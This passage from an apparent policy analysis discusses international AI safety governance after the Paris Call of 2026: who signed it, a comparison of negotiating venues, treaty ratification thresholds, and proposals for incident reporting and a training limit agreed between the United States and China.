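The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and four civil society signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

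The list has kept changing. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but drops one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text does not. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

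Only five of the 20 countries behind the September call were on the first Paris list. Some of the others may have needed more time, since the list stayed open. But the Paris Call contains commitments, and governments generally take longer to sign a text that commits them than one that calls on others to act.

The commitments are quite soft. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models within their control. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only as far as this fits existing practices. The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

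Companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments, which gives them a bigger role than observers, whereas no mine manufacturer signed the declaration that opened the landmine negotiations. The Paris Call also lacks the draft treaty and signing date that made that declaration effective. Its organisers could still add both, along with a rule for voting when consensus fails, and then no single government could stop the talks. A silent beneficiary in such a process would sign early, ask for softer wording, and never ratify.

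### The venues compared

| Venue | How it decides | Who can block | Observers and companies | US and China | Where a silent beneficiary can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue and panel | Co-chairs' summary; agreed "understandings" in 2027 | Nobody before 2027, then probably any state | Accredited groups attend | Both can attend; US at working level | In talk about capacity-building |
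| General Assembly conference | Vote, unless the mandate requires consensus | About a third of those voting | The mandate or the conference decides | Both could stay away | Behind a request for consensus |
| AI summits | States sign or don't | Nobody | Host invites; companies make pledges | China signed in 2025, both in 2026 | In a vague text |
| Council of Europe | Two-thirds to adopt; unanimity to amend | Any party, after adoption | Outside the drafting group | US signed; China absent | In the drafting group |
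| G7 | Consensus | Any of the seven | Host invites companies | US only | In private drafting |
| OECD | Mutual agreement; abstainers are not bound | Any member that votes no | Official business and union committees | US only | In closed committees |
| G20 | Consensus | Any member | Host decides | Both | Behind a larger power |
| US–China talks | Both agree | Either | None | Both | Behind the other side |
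| Standalone process | Organisers choose | Nobody, with a voting fallback | Organisers choose | Probably neither at first | Among signatories that never ratify |

### Where to start

MIRI wants to start with the two leading powers, the United States and China. According to the UN panel's first report, as Tanner and colleagues cite it, about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. An agreement between the two would therefore cover most of the computing power that matters for training. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent, because it took shape after the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967.

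The main risk is that everyone waits for talks that neither power wants. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that an agreement President Trump brokered with AI executives in September relies mainly on self-regulation. A government that asks so little of its own companies is unlikely to accept a binding limit from a rival soon. Even if the talks succeeded, the two powers might write rules that suit themselves, a complaint India has long made about the non-proliferation treaty.

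Guterres wants the UN to lead. UN News' *Guterres* (2026) quotes him saying in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies". The best evidence for his position is that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. A UN treaty would be open to all of them, and the Assembly could adopt it by majority vote. But the UN bodies have a narrow mandate, and a majority that mostly wants capacity-building might adopt a treaty that requires little of developers or that the developers' host countries ignore.

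Støre, Stubb, Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, want to start with willing states and let others join. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms, according to Zeff and colleagues. Macron argued at Bridgetown that market access should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the right to cut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". If enough governments wrote such conditions into law, companies from countries outside the process would have to meet them too. But leaders risk collecting signatures on declarations without ever writing the treaty.

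These positions partly overlap, since the September call asks UN members to consider a new institution. According to the Global Network Initiative, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the first Dialogue, hopes it will produce coalitions to carry the work forward. The positions differ mostly on which step comes first, and the right order depends on the rule a government wants.

### A procedure for choosing a venue

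1. **Settle the type of rule.** Write down what the rule would achieve if the United States and China both stayed out. If the answer is "a good deal", a blocked forum is not worth waiting for.
2. **List the states whose consent it needs.** Each name on this list is a potential veto. Leave out states whose participation would be welcome but isn't essential.
3. **Fix voting and observer rules before substance.** In an existing forum, find out who can object on the first morning. In a new one, put the voting fallback and the observers' speaking rights into the invitation, so that nobody can demand a price for them later.
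4. **Set a deadline and an exit point.** The deadline is for the text. The exit point is the date on which supporters will move if there is no text, and they should name the next venue in advance.
5. **Choose a ratification threshold that gives no single state a second veto.** Any state that can prevent entry into force can undo what the voting rule achieved, as the test-ban treaty shows.
6. **Leave a way to join later.** Accession should be open to any state that accepts the duties, without the existing parties' consent.

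The ratification threshold makes a large difference even when most states are friendly. Suppose the 18 governments Macron counted negotiated a treaty, and each independently had a 70% chance of ratifying it. If any ten ratifications were enough, the treaty would have a 94% chance of entering into force. If the ten had to include one named state, the chance would fall to 67%. If all 18 had to ratify, it would be about 0.2%.

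### Incident reporting

A rule on incident reporting can work without the leading powers, since it only needs governments that can oblige developers to report, and no single government is indispensable. The signatories of the September call and the Paris Call should therefore negotiate it in a standalone process. The OECD would be a natural alternative because of its experience with standards, but a single member could block the proposal there by voting against it.

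The invitation should promise that a two-thirds vote will decide if consensus fails. The same rule should apply to later changes in what counts as an incident, because the technology will change faster than a treaty can. Companies and campaign groups should be able to speak but not vote. Companies would have less standing than they had in the Paris Call, which they signed as equals, but they are the ones that would have to report incidents.

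Guterres's date of November 2027 would work as a deadline. If the governments had not agreed on a text by then, the willing ones could have their safety institutes exchange reports under bilateral arrangements, which need no treaty. The treaty should enter into force after any ten ratifications.

The organisers can also test how serious each signatory is by asking it to name the authority that would receive the reports. A government that supports the idea but cannot name an authority by the second meeting may be short of staff, or it may never have intended to collect reports.

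The network would mainly miss incidents inside American companies before release. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have at least signed the Paris Call, which recognises the value of sharing information on serious incidents, so they could report voluntarily while Google and Meta stayed out. The United States could join later on the same terms as everyone else.

### A limit on training

A limit on training needs the consent of both the United States and China, whatever a forum's voting rules. The two should therefore negotiate the limit itself directly, or in any forum where both are willing to do so.

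The ratification threshold is harder to design here. The obvious option is to require ratification by parties that together hold a given share of the world's computing power. On the UN panel's figures, any threshold above 25% would let the United States alone block entry into force, and any threshold above 85% would let China do so too. A threshold of 25% or less would avoid a second veto, but it could bring into force a limit that binds only one of them.

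The drafters could avoid the problem by splitting the treaty. One part would create the institution that the September call describes, with inspectors, technical standards and a duty to meet when a model crosses a threshold. This part would enter into force after any 15 ratifications. The other part, the limit, would apply only once both the United States and China had joined. Either country could still block the limit, as it can in any case, but not the preparations for it.

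The test-ban treaty offers a precedent. It has never entered into force, but its preparatory commission has built a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. The network picked up North Korea's nuclear tests.

Willing states can negotiate the institution by vote without waiting for the United States and China. They should invite American and Chinese experts as observers from the start, because a verification method that either country's engineers consider unworkable will be rejected in later talks. Chip makers and cloud companies should also attend, because they know where the chips are.

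A deadline would put little pressure on Washington or Beijing, because neither loses much from delay. It would matter more for the other governments. If the two powers have not begun talks on a limit by, say, the end of 2028, the others should stop making their plans depend on one and work on testing, incident reports and rules on use instead.

If the United States and China did agree, they could ask the Security Council to extend the limit to states that stayed out. The Council can bind every UN member, and in 2004 it required all of them to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. But Britain, France and Russia also have vetoes there, so the Council is a better place to extend a finished agreement than to negotiate one.

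The split treaty's weakness is that governments might treat the institution as a substitute for the limit. Inspectors would also soon lose their budget if they had no work. The first part of the treaty therefore needs to give them work that is useful even without a limit, such as estimating how much computing power each large data centre has and testing methods for checking what the chips are doing.
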